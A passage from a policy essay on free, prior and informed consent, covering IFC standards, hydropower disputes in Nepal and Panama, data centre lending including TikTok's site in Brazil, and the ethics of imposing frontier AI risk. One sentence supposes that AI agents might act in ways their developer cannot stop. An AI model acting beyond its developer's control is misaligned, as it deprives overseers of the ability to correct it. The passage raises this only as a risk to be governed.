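| Informed consultation and participation | The company, which must take the views into account and explain how it did so | May change the design |
| Broad Community Support | IFC staff, who judge whether the community backs the project | May cost the project its IFC loan |
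| Social licence | Nobody formally; the term describes local acceptance | May lead to protests and delay |
| A patient's consent | The patient | Stops the treatment |
| FPIC under PS7 | The Indigenous people, collectively | Leaves the company unable to meet PS7 |

Medical consent is a poor guide to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), though it is the most familiar kind. Patients decide only about their own bodies, whereas under FPIC the majority's consent binds everyone, so a family that voted against a dam may still lose its field. This is hard to avoid with a reservoir, which can't flood some households and spare their neighbours, but it makes the choice of who speaks for the community very important.

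Social licence is the vaguest term. A company can say it has one as long as nobody blocks the road, even if people are staying home because they are frightened.

### Whether it is a veto

Governments have often resisted the idea that an Indigenous people can stop a project. When the United States endorsed the UN Declaration in 2010, it said it understood FPIC to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement. On that reading, a state may proceed without consent if it has negotiated in good faith and reduced the harm as far as it can. The main argument for this is that a government answers to the whole country, and a few hundred people should not be able to keep electricity from millions. Convention 169 gives this argument some support, because if a government can't get consent for a relocation, the treaty still permits the move after a legal procedure in which the people can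 put their case.

Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for human rights researchers, takes a middle position it calls a sliding scale, in which the duty to obtain consent gets stricter as the likely harm increases. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, identified two situations in which the Declaration itself requires consent, when a project would force people off their land and when it would store hazardous materials there. Anaya argued that the same should apply to mining and drilling on Indigenous land and to other projects with a significant social or cultural impact. In 2007, in a case the Saramaka people brought against Suriname, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights similarly held that the state needed their consent for large projects that could profoundly affect their territory.

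Amnesty International gives two reasons why a state should seek consent rather than simply avoid serious harm. FPIC expresses a people's right to govern itself, and outsiders often fail to see the harm. In Amnesty's example, a government divides communal land into individual plots to give people secure titles. Poor families then sell their plots and leave, and over time the community falls apart. The community probably could have predicted this, even if officials might not have.

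That reply also shows the weak point of the sliding scale. Someone, usually the government or the company, has to decide how serious the harm is before anyone knows whether consent is required. If outsiders are bad at seeing the harm, they will also be bad at judging when it is serious enough to require consent.

The lender's version avoids part of this dispute. PS7 lists in advance the circumstances that require consent. If a community refuses, the IFC should not fund the project, but the government can still look for money elsewhere. A refusal therefore amounts to a veto only if nobody else would fund the project.

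### How consent fails in practice

Upper Trishuli-1 is a 216-megawatt hydropower project on a river north of Kathmandu, in the homeland of the Tamang people. It cost $647 million and is the largest foreign direct investment in Nepal's history. IFC's *Environmental & Social Review Summary* (2018) describes the project's consent process as Nepal's first. On 1 November 2018, the company, local government representatives and a council of 87 Tamang signed an agreement recording the consent.

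*Free, Prior and Informed Consent of the Tamang Indigenous Peoples of Nepal* (Rai, 2023) checked that process against PS7. Rai, who was the World Bank's adviser on Indigenous peoples until 2012, did the study with two colleagues for the charity Oxfam. They held ten focus groups, with 238 people in all, and 27 interviews. The company and its lenders commented on the draft. The team could not see unpublished project documents.

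Its most serious finding is that consent came too late, by seven years on Rai's count. The company had begun taking Tamang land before 2012, at prices set by a committee that included the company's head, and it continued to take land and move people after PS7 came into force. The IFC's board approved the investment in March 2019, so the consent was prior from the lender's side, but families who had already lost their land could no longer refuse to give it up.

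The council was another weakness. Rai found that its members had been informally selected and had no mandate from their villages. Rai also found that the company had bypassed the customary institutions that manage Tamang forests, water and common land. The company allowed two months for the process, but Rai thought the villages needed at least six. Eleven of the 21 settlements that Rai counted as affected took no part. Much of the disagreement about consent is about which settlements were affected. The IFC counted ten as directly affected, while Rai also included those in the dam's catchment and those affected by its roads and work sites.

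Language barriers made all of this worse. Many Tamang women and elders speak little Nepali, according to Rai, and Tamang people generally don't read English. Bretton Woods Project recorded Bishwash Nepali's complaint that documents were not translated and that communities had asked repeatedly but still did not learn what their rights were.

The Kathmandu Post's *A case study of the first FDI hydropower project in Nepal* (2026) defends the project as one built around Indigenous rights and consent, and points to its Indigenous Peoples Plan. The 2015 earthquake also made the IFC's work harder, because it devastated the area and scattered the people of the ten settlements among camps. That helps explain a delay after 2015, but not why the company took land before then without asking. Consent still came late, even if the plan for sharing benefits is good.

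In Panama the process started early but also went wrong, because negotiators settled the route of a power line before anyone had studied the line's impacts. The IFC was advising ETESA, the state electricity transmission company, on the 330-kilometre line, which would cross the territory of the Ngäbe and Buglé peoples. In December 2017, ETESA began talks with government-recognised representatives. The talks were supposed to cover only permission to study the impacts, but they also produced agreements on the route through the territory and on how to share the benefits.

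CAO's *Compliance Investigation of IFC's Environmental and Social Performance* (2022) credits the IFC with getting ETESA to start the process early, but finds that the IFC did not advise ETESA to identify who was affected before starting. The process left out Indigenous communities in Norte de Santa Fé, a region that has about 6,500 Indigenous people but that the state doesn't recognise as Indigenous territory. It also gave too small a role to traditional authorities and women. CAO relied on documents and interviews because the pandemic prevented a visit and ETESA did not make itself available.

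Sometimes no one is required to seek consent. Limbu communities in eastern Nepal complained in 2025 that a developer was building a cable car on a sacred mountain without their consent. The IFC had agreed to advise a related company, but ended that work before the planned check against the Performance Standards. CAO (2026) found preliminary signs of harm to the communities, but closed the case in July because the IFC had neither financed the cable car nor advised the developer on it. The IFC had also taken about 22 months to disclose its involvement, although the limit was 60 days.

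A report on four Nepali hydropower projects, including Upper Trishuli-1, found that developers had either skipped FPIC or carried it out only for show, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society report alleges that Indigenous Peoples rights were denied*. The report is weaker corroboration than it looks, because much of the critical evidence from Nepal comes through one organisation. LAHURNIP, a Nepali association of Indigenous rights lawyers, produced the report with Accountability Counsel (2025), co-published Rai's study and represented the Limbu complainants.

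The broadest review, *Voluntary standards and FPIC* (Wilson, 2020), is more cautious. Wilson analysed 84 papers on how certification schemes and similar initiatives in mining, forestry and farming handle consent. She concluded that FPIC had become an accepted norm in industry, but found far less evidence that companies had put it into practice successfully. She found very little evidence that voluntary schemes protected Indigenous rights where governments did not. The review's publisher, ISEAL, is an association of such schemes, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failures. But Wilson found little field research, partly because many sites are remote and consent is hard to verify, so some successes may have gone unrecorded.

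### The proposal to require community support everywhere

The families in the imaginary valley would get this protection only if they were Indigenous. Otherwise, they would have only the IFC's Broad Community Support test. Inclusive Development International's *Incorporation of a new Broad Community Support requirement* (2026) counted 172 category A projects that the IFC disclosed between January 2012 and October 2025. The IFC had found community support in 31 of them, or 18%. It listed 17 as still under assessment and marked the other 124 "not applicable" without explanation. These figures show that the IFC rarely applies the test, even to the projects it considers most dangerous, though they don't show that communities opposed the other projects.

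The group, which campaigns for people harmed by development projects, wants to place the duty on companies. Its May 2026 proposal would require every high-risk project to have an agreement with the community on design, ways to avoid harm and a package of benefits. The IFC would check the agreement before paying out money and write it into the loan, and communities might be able to enforce it themselves. The group also asks the IFC to consider including category B projects. Indigenous peoples would keep their separate and stronger right to FPIC.

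Its main argument is that conflict costs more than agreement. It cites a Harvard study that estimated delays at a large mine cost up to $20 million a week, and an Inter-American Development Bank study that found delays in 81% of 200 infrastructure projects with local conflicts. Both studies selected projects for having conflicts, so they show that conflict is expensive, but not how often projects without community support run into it or how often an agreement would have prevented it.

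According to Inclusive Development International, IFC staff replied in April that the group had misunderstood the rule, which binds the IFC and not its clients, and that clearer guidance and more disclosure would address its concerns. Their reply describes the current rule but offers little reason to keep it.

Three other objections are stronger. A village that knows the loan depends on its signature can hold out for far more than its losses. An ordinary town may have no customary institution to speak for it, so the company will be tempted to sign with whichever local leaders are easiest to deal with, as Rai found in Nepal. And a company that finds the IFC too demanding may borrow from a lender without these requirements. The proposal partly answers the second objection, since the group also wants communities to have independent lawyers and technical experts. It answers the other two less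 well, relying on the claim that agreements save companies more than they cost. That is presumably not always true, since companies would otherwise seek agreements without being required to.

### Indigenous knowledge as training data

FPIC requires a group with recognised members and a way to make decisions together. Most people affected by AI don't form such a group, but Indigenous peoples do. If a company built a data centre on their land, PS7's land clause would apply as it does to any other building. PS7's clause on commercial use of knowledge doesn't depend on a building, so it could also apply to training data, though this is an inference because the IFC wrote the clause in 2012 without AI in mind.

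A people whose language has 9,000 speakers might have a radio station with forty years of recordings of news, weather, songs and elders explaining which plants bring down a fever. A developer might want to train a general-purpose model on all of these recordings so that it can speak the language.

The clause clearly covers the elders' explanations, because the IFC lists commercial use of traditional medicinal knowledge as an example in PS8, its standard on cultural heritage. It probably covers the songs too. The weather reports are doubtful, because PS7 treats a distinct language as one sign that a group is Indigenous but doesn't list language among the things a company needs consent to use. A developer could argue that it is only learning grammar and pronunciation. The people could answer that all their other practices depend on their language. The text doesn't settle this, but a revised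 standard could do so in a sentence.

Where the clause does apply, the developer would have to tell the people their rights under national law, what product it plans to sell and what the consequences might be. It would then need to get their consent and share the benefits fairly. A licence from the radio station would not be enough, even if the station owned the copyright. The FAO manual describes a similar mistake, in which a project manager presented a letter from a regional authority as proof of consent when nobody had asked the community. A form signed by each speaker would not be enough either, because no individual can give away knowledge that belongs to the whole community.

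Much training data comes from the web, and a developer that copies billions of pages may not know that it has the recordings, let alone whom to ask. PS7 also requires companies to look for Indigenous communities within the project's area of influence, but these speakers may live thousands of kilometres from the developer. For the standard to work for training data, developers have to start the search from the language or the archive instead of a geographic area.

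Indigenous researchers have developed their own rules for data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the older FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data easy to find and reuse and have little to do with who holds power over it. In New Zealand, the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga holds that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built speech recognition for te reo Māori from its community's recordings, under a licence based on guardianship rather than ownership. In 2023 its staff criticised OpenAI for training the speech model Whisper on Māori audio from the web.

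These approaches go further than PS7 in one respect. PS7 asks for consent to a particular project, whereas "authority to control" continues after the data changes hands and covers uses nobody foresaw. A people can refuse to hand over an archive it holds, but the CARE principles have no lender to enforce them against a developer that already has a copy.

### Consent to a model release

If the developer handles the archive properly and then wants to release the finished model, it is much less certain that the 9,000 speakers could give free, prior and informed consent to the release.

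They could refuse to let the developer use their recordings or offer their language, but they could hardly refuse the release itself, since the model would still answer questions about them in English and a health ministry could still use it on their medical records. Their choice also might not be very free. If the ministry plans to run its telephone health line on the model, a refusal could leave elders without advice in their own language. The developer's launch date is also the kind of outside deadline that the FAO's definition rules out. Everyone else whom a release might affect has no institution that could give or refuse consent on their behalf.

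The right time to ask depends on what people are consenting to. Consent to use the recordings has to come before training. A developer can delete the recordings later, but it can't reliably remove what the model has learned from them without retraining it, so withdrawing consent at that point would achieve little. For harm the model might do to them, release is the more natural time to ask, because few outsiders can use the model before then. The form of release also matters, because a developer can switch off an online service but can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

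The developer should therefore ask at least twice, and the FAO manual already has people give or withhold consent in phases. In Panama, early permission to study the line grew into agreement on its route. Permission to train and test a model could likewise turn into permission to release it, especially once the developer has spent heavily on training. The developer also should not wait until the end to ask, as the company did at Upper Trishuli-1.

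Making consent informed is the hardest part, because before training, a developer can't list everything the model will be able to do, and testing afterwards will miss some abilities. Dams can also have unexpected effects, such as earthquakes, but they don't turn out to have abilities their engineers never intended. PS7 requires the developer to explain only the "potential consequences" of commercial use, which leaves room for uncertainty. The developer could give the speakers its test results in their language, tell them what it has not tested, and pay for an expert of their choosing to check this information.

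It could also ask for consent to fewer uses. Amnesty International recommends that an agreement specify which changes require new consent and when the people may withdraw their consent. The speakers might agree to a tool that transcribes their radio archive but refuse anything that gives medical advice or imitates an elder's voice. A small model built only for transcription could meet those terms. They would be much harder to meet with a general-purpose model, because training it to transcribe the elders may also teach it to talk like them.

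## Data centres, where the standards already apply

The lenders' standards fit data centres more easily than training data or model releases, because a data centre is a building on a site and banks often lend for one much as they would for a dam. About 20 banks were providing roughly $18 billion of project finance for a campus in New Mexico tied to the software company Oracle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). In July, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) announced a $180 million loan from four banks to expand two data centres in the Mexican state of Querétaro. The standards apply without adaptation when a bank that has signed the Equator Principles makes a loan like these.

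### The guidance of May 2026

In May 2026, the organisation behind the Equator Principles published guidance for banks on data centre projects (Equator Principles, 2026). The engineering firm Arup wrote the guidance, which creates no new requirements or rights. People who live beside a data centre can therefore quote it to a bank but can't enforce it, and each bank still decides according to its own policies.

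The guidance keeps the IFC's three risk categories. Arup advises banks to assume that a data centre could do significant harm until the borrower supplies enough information to justify dropping that assumption. Features that point to category A include undeveloped land, extensive new power and water works, water-intensive cooling in a dry region, displaced residents and new fossil-fuel generation on site. Category B suits a small or medium-sized centre in an established industrial area that relies mostly on existing utilities. Category C is for refits inside an existing building. Because a project can have features of more than one category, Arup gives three hypothetical examples.

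| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1 GW, ten buildings | Up to about 80 MW, two buildings | About 5 MW, part of an existing building |
| Site | Undeveloped semi-arid land beside small communities | Former warehouse site in an industrial area | Established commercial area |
| New outside works | Gas plant, substation, power line, renewable energy farm | Wastewater upgrade | None |
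| Main concerns | Water, land, habitats, local opposition | Noise, generator fumes, wastewater works | Noise, refrigerant leaks, electronic waste |
| What the bank asks for | A full impact study | A check of existing studies against the Performance Standards, with more work if needed | A refrigerant plan but no impact study |

A 100-megawatt (MW) data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by the environmental news site Mongabay. At one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, the category A campus would use as much as a million households.

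Arup places this campus in a Designated Country, where banks normally rely on national law, which in this case doesn't require an impact study. Arup concludes that the law is not enough and also applies PS1, PS3 and PS4. It recommends that banks consider doing the same in real Designated Countries, because regulators there may not have caught up with large data centres. The recommendation is a notable concession because Designated Countries include the United States, but it isn't binding.

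The example is weaker on timing. Construction of the campus has already begun and nobody has consulted the neighbours, although a chart elsewhere in the guidance shows that a bank has the most influence during early design, when the developer can still change the site and the cooling system. The bank has to ask for a full study and make consultation a priority, but Arup doesn't list a pause in construction among the actions. Arup also names possible displacement as a key risk but omits PS5, the standard on resettlement, from the list of applicable standards.

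### Gas plants, pipes and power lines

Much of the harm a data centre does can happen off site. PS1 uses the term "associated facilities" for off-site works that the project's funding doesn't cover, that nobody would have built or expanded without the project, and without which the project would not be viable. Arup's examples for data centres include substations, power lines, gas plants, water mains, sewage works and landing stations for undersea cables.

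Water use shows why associated facilities matter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion. A study limited to the data centre sites would miss more than nine-tenths of the total. Including associated facilities would still leave some of it out, because the definition covers only what somebody builds or expands for the project, and so excludes an old coal plant that generates more power to supply a new data centre.

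Gas plants are becoming the most contentious of these facilities. Developers can build a data centre faster than a grid operator can connect it, and Arup reports that more of them are using on-site generators in the meantime. If the borrower controls the generators, the bank may treat them as part of the project. If a utility owns them, they may be associated facilities, which the bank should still assess even though the borrower may have little power to change how they run.

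The best-known American dispute of this kind is over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which turned a disused appliance factory in south-west Memphis into a data centre in 2024. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025. County health officials held that temporary turbines needed no air permit in their first year, and in July 2025 they issued a permit for 15. The exhaust reached residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industry nearby.

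Under the guidance, reusing a factory would point towards category B and running gas turbines on site towards category A. A cautious bank would have chosen A and asked for a full study, whatever county officials thought the law allowed. But the bank could have insisted on the study only if xAI had asked it for a loan on the site.

### When the tenant runs the computers

A developer often borrows to build a data centre for somebody else to use. In a "core and shell" deal, the developer puts up the building, and the tenant installs and runs the computers. The developer makes the promises to the bank, but the tenant decides how heavily to use the computers and therefore how much power and cooling they need.

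Electricity use can account for up to 80% of a data centre's lifetime emissions, before accounting for renewable energy or offsets. In a core and shell deal, emissions from the tenant's electricity use are indirect emissions of a kind that the Equator Principles don't require the borrower to count. A developer could therefore leave out most of the project's emissions and still comply. Arup encourages borrowers to include these emissions voluntarily.

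Arup's main remedy is the lease, which can set efficiency targets and give the developer rights to data and audits. Arup also observes that big technology companies often impose strict environmental requirements on the buildings they rent. They may do so for energy efficiency, which saves them money, but a developer seems less likely to make a tenant accept an unwelcome limit on water use when the tenant's rent will repay the loan.

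### Objections from neighbours

Arup writes that data centres typically have "limited direct community interface", which is probably true of the small refit in category C. It adds that data centres can put indirect pressure on land, energy and water, and it calls early engagement essential, but it treats public opposition largely as a risk to the project. It covers Indigenous peoples in one short paragraph, along with wildlife, displacement and cultural heritage, and does not mention FPIC. Banks still have to follow the wider framework. According to the Equator Principles' *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous People* (2020), every covered project that affects Indigenous peoples needs at least informed consultation and participation.

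Indigenous people, residents and trade unions in Santiago, Chile, protested against a Google data centre that they feared would worsen the city's water shortage. Mongabay reports that an environmental tribunal suspended construction in 2024 because nobody had properly considered the environmental impact. Google said later that year that it would restart the permit process for the $200 million project with an air-cooled design. Chile is a Designated Country, so Equator banks would have relied on Chilean law. In this case the law served the purpose of a lender's impact study by forcing a change of cooling system while one was still possible, though only after years of protest.

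Meta's planned data centre in east Tulsa, Oklahoma, which will cost more than $1 billion, has divided people there. Cheyenna Morgan, a Keetoowah Cherokee organiser who campaigns against it, told Mongabay that local electricity bills had already risen. In March 2026, the city council passed a moratorium on data centre construction to allow more time to assess the project's impact. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums too.

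A tribal government that bans construction on land it governs doesn't need a lender to enforce its refusal. It can't ban construction just across the boundary, even if a site there draws on the same river or grid, so a lender's standards could still help in those cases.

### Owning a share of the site

The Woodland Cree First Nation, in the Canadian province of Alberta, announced plans in 2026 for a 650 MW data centre in which it has a 51% stake. An idle power plant would supply the electricity. The stake brings a share of the profits and, if the shares carry ordinary voting rights, a say in decisions long after the centre opens. PS7 gives Indigenous peoples no comparable power once construction is under way.

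Ownership has its own problems. The nation could lose money if the tenant leaves, and its leaders would have to promote the project while also speaking for any members it harms. Their decision to invest doesn't prove that the community consented. Neighbouring communities would be exposed to the noise without receiving any of the profits. The centre is still only planned, so there is no evidence from it yet of how ownership works in practice.

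Most communities can't buy half a data centre, so a community benefit agreement is more realistic for them. The developer might promise a noise limit, local jobs and money for a new water main, and in return residents usually agree not to fight the permits. Residents who sign can sue the developer themselves, whereas only the bank can enforce a loan covenant. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) also expects these agreements to reduce costly delays.

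Residents have the most power to negotiate an agreement before the developer has its permits. A moratorium like Tulsa's can add to that power, because waiting costs the developer money. Good advice also helps. In New Zealand, the Māori data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga has prepared material for tribal leaders on the impacts of large data centres and what to consider before signing anything. A lender could strengthen residents' position further by withholding funds until the developer has an agreement with them, as Inclusive Development International proposes for all high-risk projects.

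At a July 2026 meeting of the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, Indigenous leaders, government representatives and experts called for data centre projects to comply with FPIC, though this call was not binding. Maren Storslett, a member of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, said that large data centres were already putting great pressure on Sámi territory. Rochelle Diver of the International Indian Treaty Council went further and asked for support for a moratorium on data centres.

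The demands for FPIC and for a general moratorium also conflict. FPIC would let each people accept or refuse a project, while a moratorium would stop the Woodland Cree from building the data centre they want. The best argument for a moratorium is that a company can finish a data centre before a community has had a chance to decide. This is roughly what is happening to the Anacé in Brazil.

### The Anacé and TikTok's data centre

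The Anacé are an Indigenous people in Ceará, a drought-prone state in north-east Brazil. The company Omnia is building a data centre for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on land the Anacé claim beside the port of Pecém. ByteDance has contracted all of the initial 200 MW. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the site covers about 70 hectares and lies two kilometres from the Cauípe Lagoon. The Cauípe River runs through all of the Anacé's territory.

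In August 2025, the Anacé asked federal authorities to halt the project, according to Rest of World's *Indigenous group in Brazil takes TikTok to court over planned data center* (2025). Officials had not consulted the Anacé because the group had no official title to the land, according to People of Color in Tech's *An Indigenous Group In Brazil Is Planning To Take TikTok To Court* (2025). In December, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency asked the state's environmental regulator to suspend the installation licence, according to Folha de São Paulo's *FUNAI requests suspension of TikTok data centre licence* (2025). Omnia began building the next month.

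Federal prosecutors and public defenders sued in September 2026 to keep the centre from opening until the Anacé have been consulted and a full impact study has been done, according to CNN Brasil's *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (2026). The state had approved the project through a simplified procedure. Fischer's *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (2026) reported that four civil society groups went further and asked for construction to stop at once.

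Omnia has kept building. By mid-September it had finished the structure of the first of two main buildings and still planned to open in July 2027, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026). A company director said the lawsuit's demands concerned only the operating phase and that Omnia would provide all the clarifications needed.

BNP Paribas, an Equator Principles signatory since 2008, was leading a $1.2 billion loan for the site in early September and looking for other banks to share it, according to Proximo's *Patria's $1.2bn Brazil data centre in pre-FC syndication* (2026). Signatories report on covered loans only after the deals close (Equator Principles, *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*), so outsiders can't yet check how the bank applied the standards at Pecém.

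If it did apply them, it would first have had to choose a category. The industrial port zone points to B, but the project's size, the nearby lagoon and the Anacé's claim to the land point to A, and Arup's advice to start cautiously should settle the matter. Brazil isn't a Designated Country, so the Performance Standards apply in full. The main requirements would have been these:

| Requirement | When it was due | What happened |
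|---|---|---|
| A full impact study, including alternatives to the site and design | While Omnia could still change them | The state used a simplified procedure |
| Informed consultation and participation with the Anacé | Before building began in January 2026 | Officials did not consult them |
| FPIC, if the Anacé traditionally own or use the site | Before building began | The Anacé asked the authorities to halt the project |
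| A study of any power plants and lines built for the site | With the main impact study | Omnia signed a wind power contract in May 2026 |

PS7 would have made the biggest difference on the question of title, because it goes by traditional ownership or use. Omnia would have had to find out how the Anacé used the site, even though they lacked official title to it. If they had traditionally used it, Omnia would have needed their consent. If they used only the river and the land beyond the site, they would probably have had a right to be consulted but not to refuse.

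Where consent applies, the lender's standard, PS7, would have required the Anacé's agreement before construction began, while the prosecutors' lawsuit demands only consultation before the centre opens. By July 2027, the Anacé may be able to influence how much water the centre uses, but would have little say in whether it should be there.

The impact study might also have had to extend well beyond Pecém. The wind power contract is worth $2 billion over 20 years and involves a 630 MW wind complex and a second wind farm, according to Reuters' *Brazil's Omnia, Casa dos Ventos sign $2 billion energy deal* (2026). People living near either site would belong in the same study only if the supplier would not have built or expanded that site without this customer.

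All this assumes that a bank was there to ask. A bank that joined in September 2026 would have arrived eight months after construction started. It could still withhold money until Omnia finished a proper study and negotiated with the Anacé, but it would be too late to get their consent before construction. Refusing to lend might not stop the project. The loan is only about 3% of the roughly $40 billion that TikTok plans to invest there by 2035, according to fDi Intelligence's *TikTok's massive data centre in Brazil raises concerns* (2026), so someone else could probably provide the money. If a bank had been involved earlier, the Anacé would most likely have joined the discussion while the design could still change, though the site might have stayed the same.

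### What runs inside the building

Even a bank that did everything right at Pecém would have dealt only with the site and its supply lines. Arup discusses what happens on the computers in one short passage. It warns that a data centre can threaten privacy and free expression, for example if a government can intercept data there or order a network shutdown, but notes that operators usually don't control what their customers do. It leaves each bank to assess data use and the centre's intended purpose against the bank's own list of activities it won't fund. A bank could turn down a centre built for mass surveillance if its list covered that.

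The guidance sets no standard for an AI model that a tenant trains or runs in the building. The bank doesn't have to ask how the developer tested the model or what its agents might do to strangers. If the model that marked down the job applicant ran at Pecém, the loan terms could limit noise from the cooling fans but would do nothing for the applicant.

Lenders to data centres would find it hard to do much more. The same computers can recommend videos one month and run AI agents the next, while a loan lasts for years. A developer can also run one model in several data centres with different lenders, so if one bank set conditions on the model, the developer could move the work elsewhere.

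## Consent when a whole population is exposed to risk

A loan agreement for a data centre can protect the people who live beside it, but the worst harms people fear from frontier AI could affect people anywhere. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or agents built on it might act in ways their developer can't stop. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that these dangers could stem largely from a small number of decisions inside a few companies, such as whether to release a model. Everyone else bears part of the risk, and no institution can consent on behalf of them all.

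### The argument from imposed risk

Some moral philosophers hold that nobody may put others in grave danger without their consent. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Exposing people to a grave risk wrongs them even if they escape unhurt, unless something justifies it.
2. People have a right not to be exposed to such risks by others.
3. Only the people exposed can waive that right. Benefits to somebody else don't cancel it.
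4. Releasing a sufficiently capable model exposes everyone to a grave risk.
5. Everyone has not consented, and nobody has authority to consent for them.

It follows that no company may release such a model. Philosophers developed the first three premises for cases such as pollution and traffic, and applying them to AI is an inference.

The usual illustration of premise 1 is Russian roulette. If a stranger loads a revolver with one bullet, holds it to a sleeper's head, pulls the trigger and hears a click, the sleeper has lost nothing and may never find out. Most people would still say the stranger wronged the sleeper.

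The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a "prima facie" right not to have others put their health or property at risk. This means the right holds unless a good enough reason overrides it.

The argument departs from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, at premise 3. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, objects that utilitarians can justify any disadvantage to one person by a large enough advantage to another. They also see no moral difference between taking a risk oneself for some gain and imposing the same risk on someone else for the same gain.

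Premise 4 is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is disputed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report by the World Internet Conference, finds that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems already cause harm, but says experts still understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues also describe estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable.

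That uncertainty does not excuse developers. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have been wrong before, and that for non-experts the chance of expert error may be the largest part of the danger. If a developer estimates the chance of disaster at one in a million, a sensible outsider will mostly consider whether the developer can know that.

### Why the rule can't be absolute

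The main objection to requiring consent from everyone an act endangers is that it would forbid ordinary activities such as cooking and travel. In an example associated with the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, people who light a gas stove put their neighbours at a tiny risk of dying in an explosion. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of driving to work, which endangers others because the brakes might fail. Airliners also fly over houses whose owners never agreed to the risk.

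An obvious fix is to exempt small risks, but that requires deciding how small they must be. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a chance of harm could still violate a person's rights, and philosophers have not settled on an answer. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* is one later work that returns to Nozick and Thomson on this question. Regulators have still had to set numerical thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public "broadly acceptable" if it is below one in a million per plant per year.

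Limits on individual risk don't carry over well to a danger that everybody shares. Suppose an activity gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. If the chances are independent, as they roughly are in traffic, about 8,000 people die every year. If the only danger is a single event that would kill everyone, there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that humanity ends. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so both activities would pass or fail the same limit on individual risk.

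Three replies try to explain why driving is acceptable without giving up the right altogether.

Hansson argues that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. A review of John Oberdiek's work on imposed risk, published on the legal site Jotwell, similarly suggests that it may be too strict to condemn risks that run both ways when people share the benefits widely. The reviewer admits that the case is harder for a pedestrian who never drives. Frontier AI resembles the pedestrian's case more than the driver's, because a handful of developers create the risk and a farmer in Malawi can't create a matching one for them. The farmer may gain from better medicines or crop advice, but that has to be shown for the farmer specifically, which a figure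 for world output can't do.

**Hypothetical consent.** Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an act. Suppose a disease kills one person in 1,000, and a vaccine that prevents it kills one in 100,000. Everyone has good reason to accept the vaccine beforehand, but it will kill a few people while protecting the rest. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards. Endörfer asks what society owes people who foreseeably suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from activities that are risky but very useful.

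Compensation is one possible answer, but it works only if somebody can identify the victims. In Hansson's example, 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. About 15 fall ill, ten of whom would have done so anyway, and doctors cannot tell which ten. A chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5% also makes about five more people ill, but that increase cannot be distinguished from random variation. An AI model that made fraud slightly more common would likewise leave victims who could not be distinguished from people who would have been defrauded anyway. Compensation might also fail after a large enough catastrophe because nobody would be able to pay it.

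A deeper problem with hypothetical consent is that nobody has given it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The thought experiment can show that terms are reasonable, but it gives a developer no authority to decide in its own favour that they are, especially when the odds are unknown.

**Democratic authorisation.** Driving is lawful because legislatures allow it, on conditions such as licences, speed limits and insurance. Citizens who would rather ban cars are still bound by the law, because they had a vote and can try again. This is the best of the three replies, since it relies on a real decision that people can reverse, rather than on imaginary agreement. But it covers only those who live under the legislature, and a model released in California also reaches people elsewhere.

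The objection therefore defeats the strict rule but not a narrower one. Under the narrower rule, a few parties who impose a grave risk on people who can't impose it back need permission from an institution those people can hold to account. This leaves the question of which institution could give that permission for frontier AI.

### Laws, votes and assemblies

A national law is the strongest candidate. It can forbid a release, set conditions and bind those who disagree, and a later parliament can repeal it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much AI risk is too much, and note that the public can take part, as it did when American nuclear regulators consulted it on their safety goals in the early 1980s. The bills now before Congress could give American voters this kind of authority.

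Referendums put the question to voters directly. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. About 50.5% voted against, and the plant never ran. The vote shows that a population can refuse a technology even after somebody has paid for it. But the yes-or-no format left no room for conditions, though the margin was only about one percentage point. Austrians also had no vote when the Czech Republic started a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border, in 2000.

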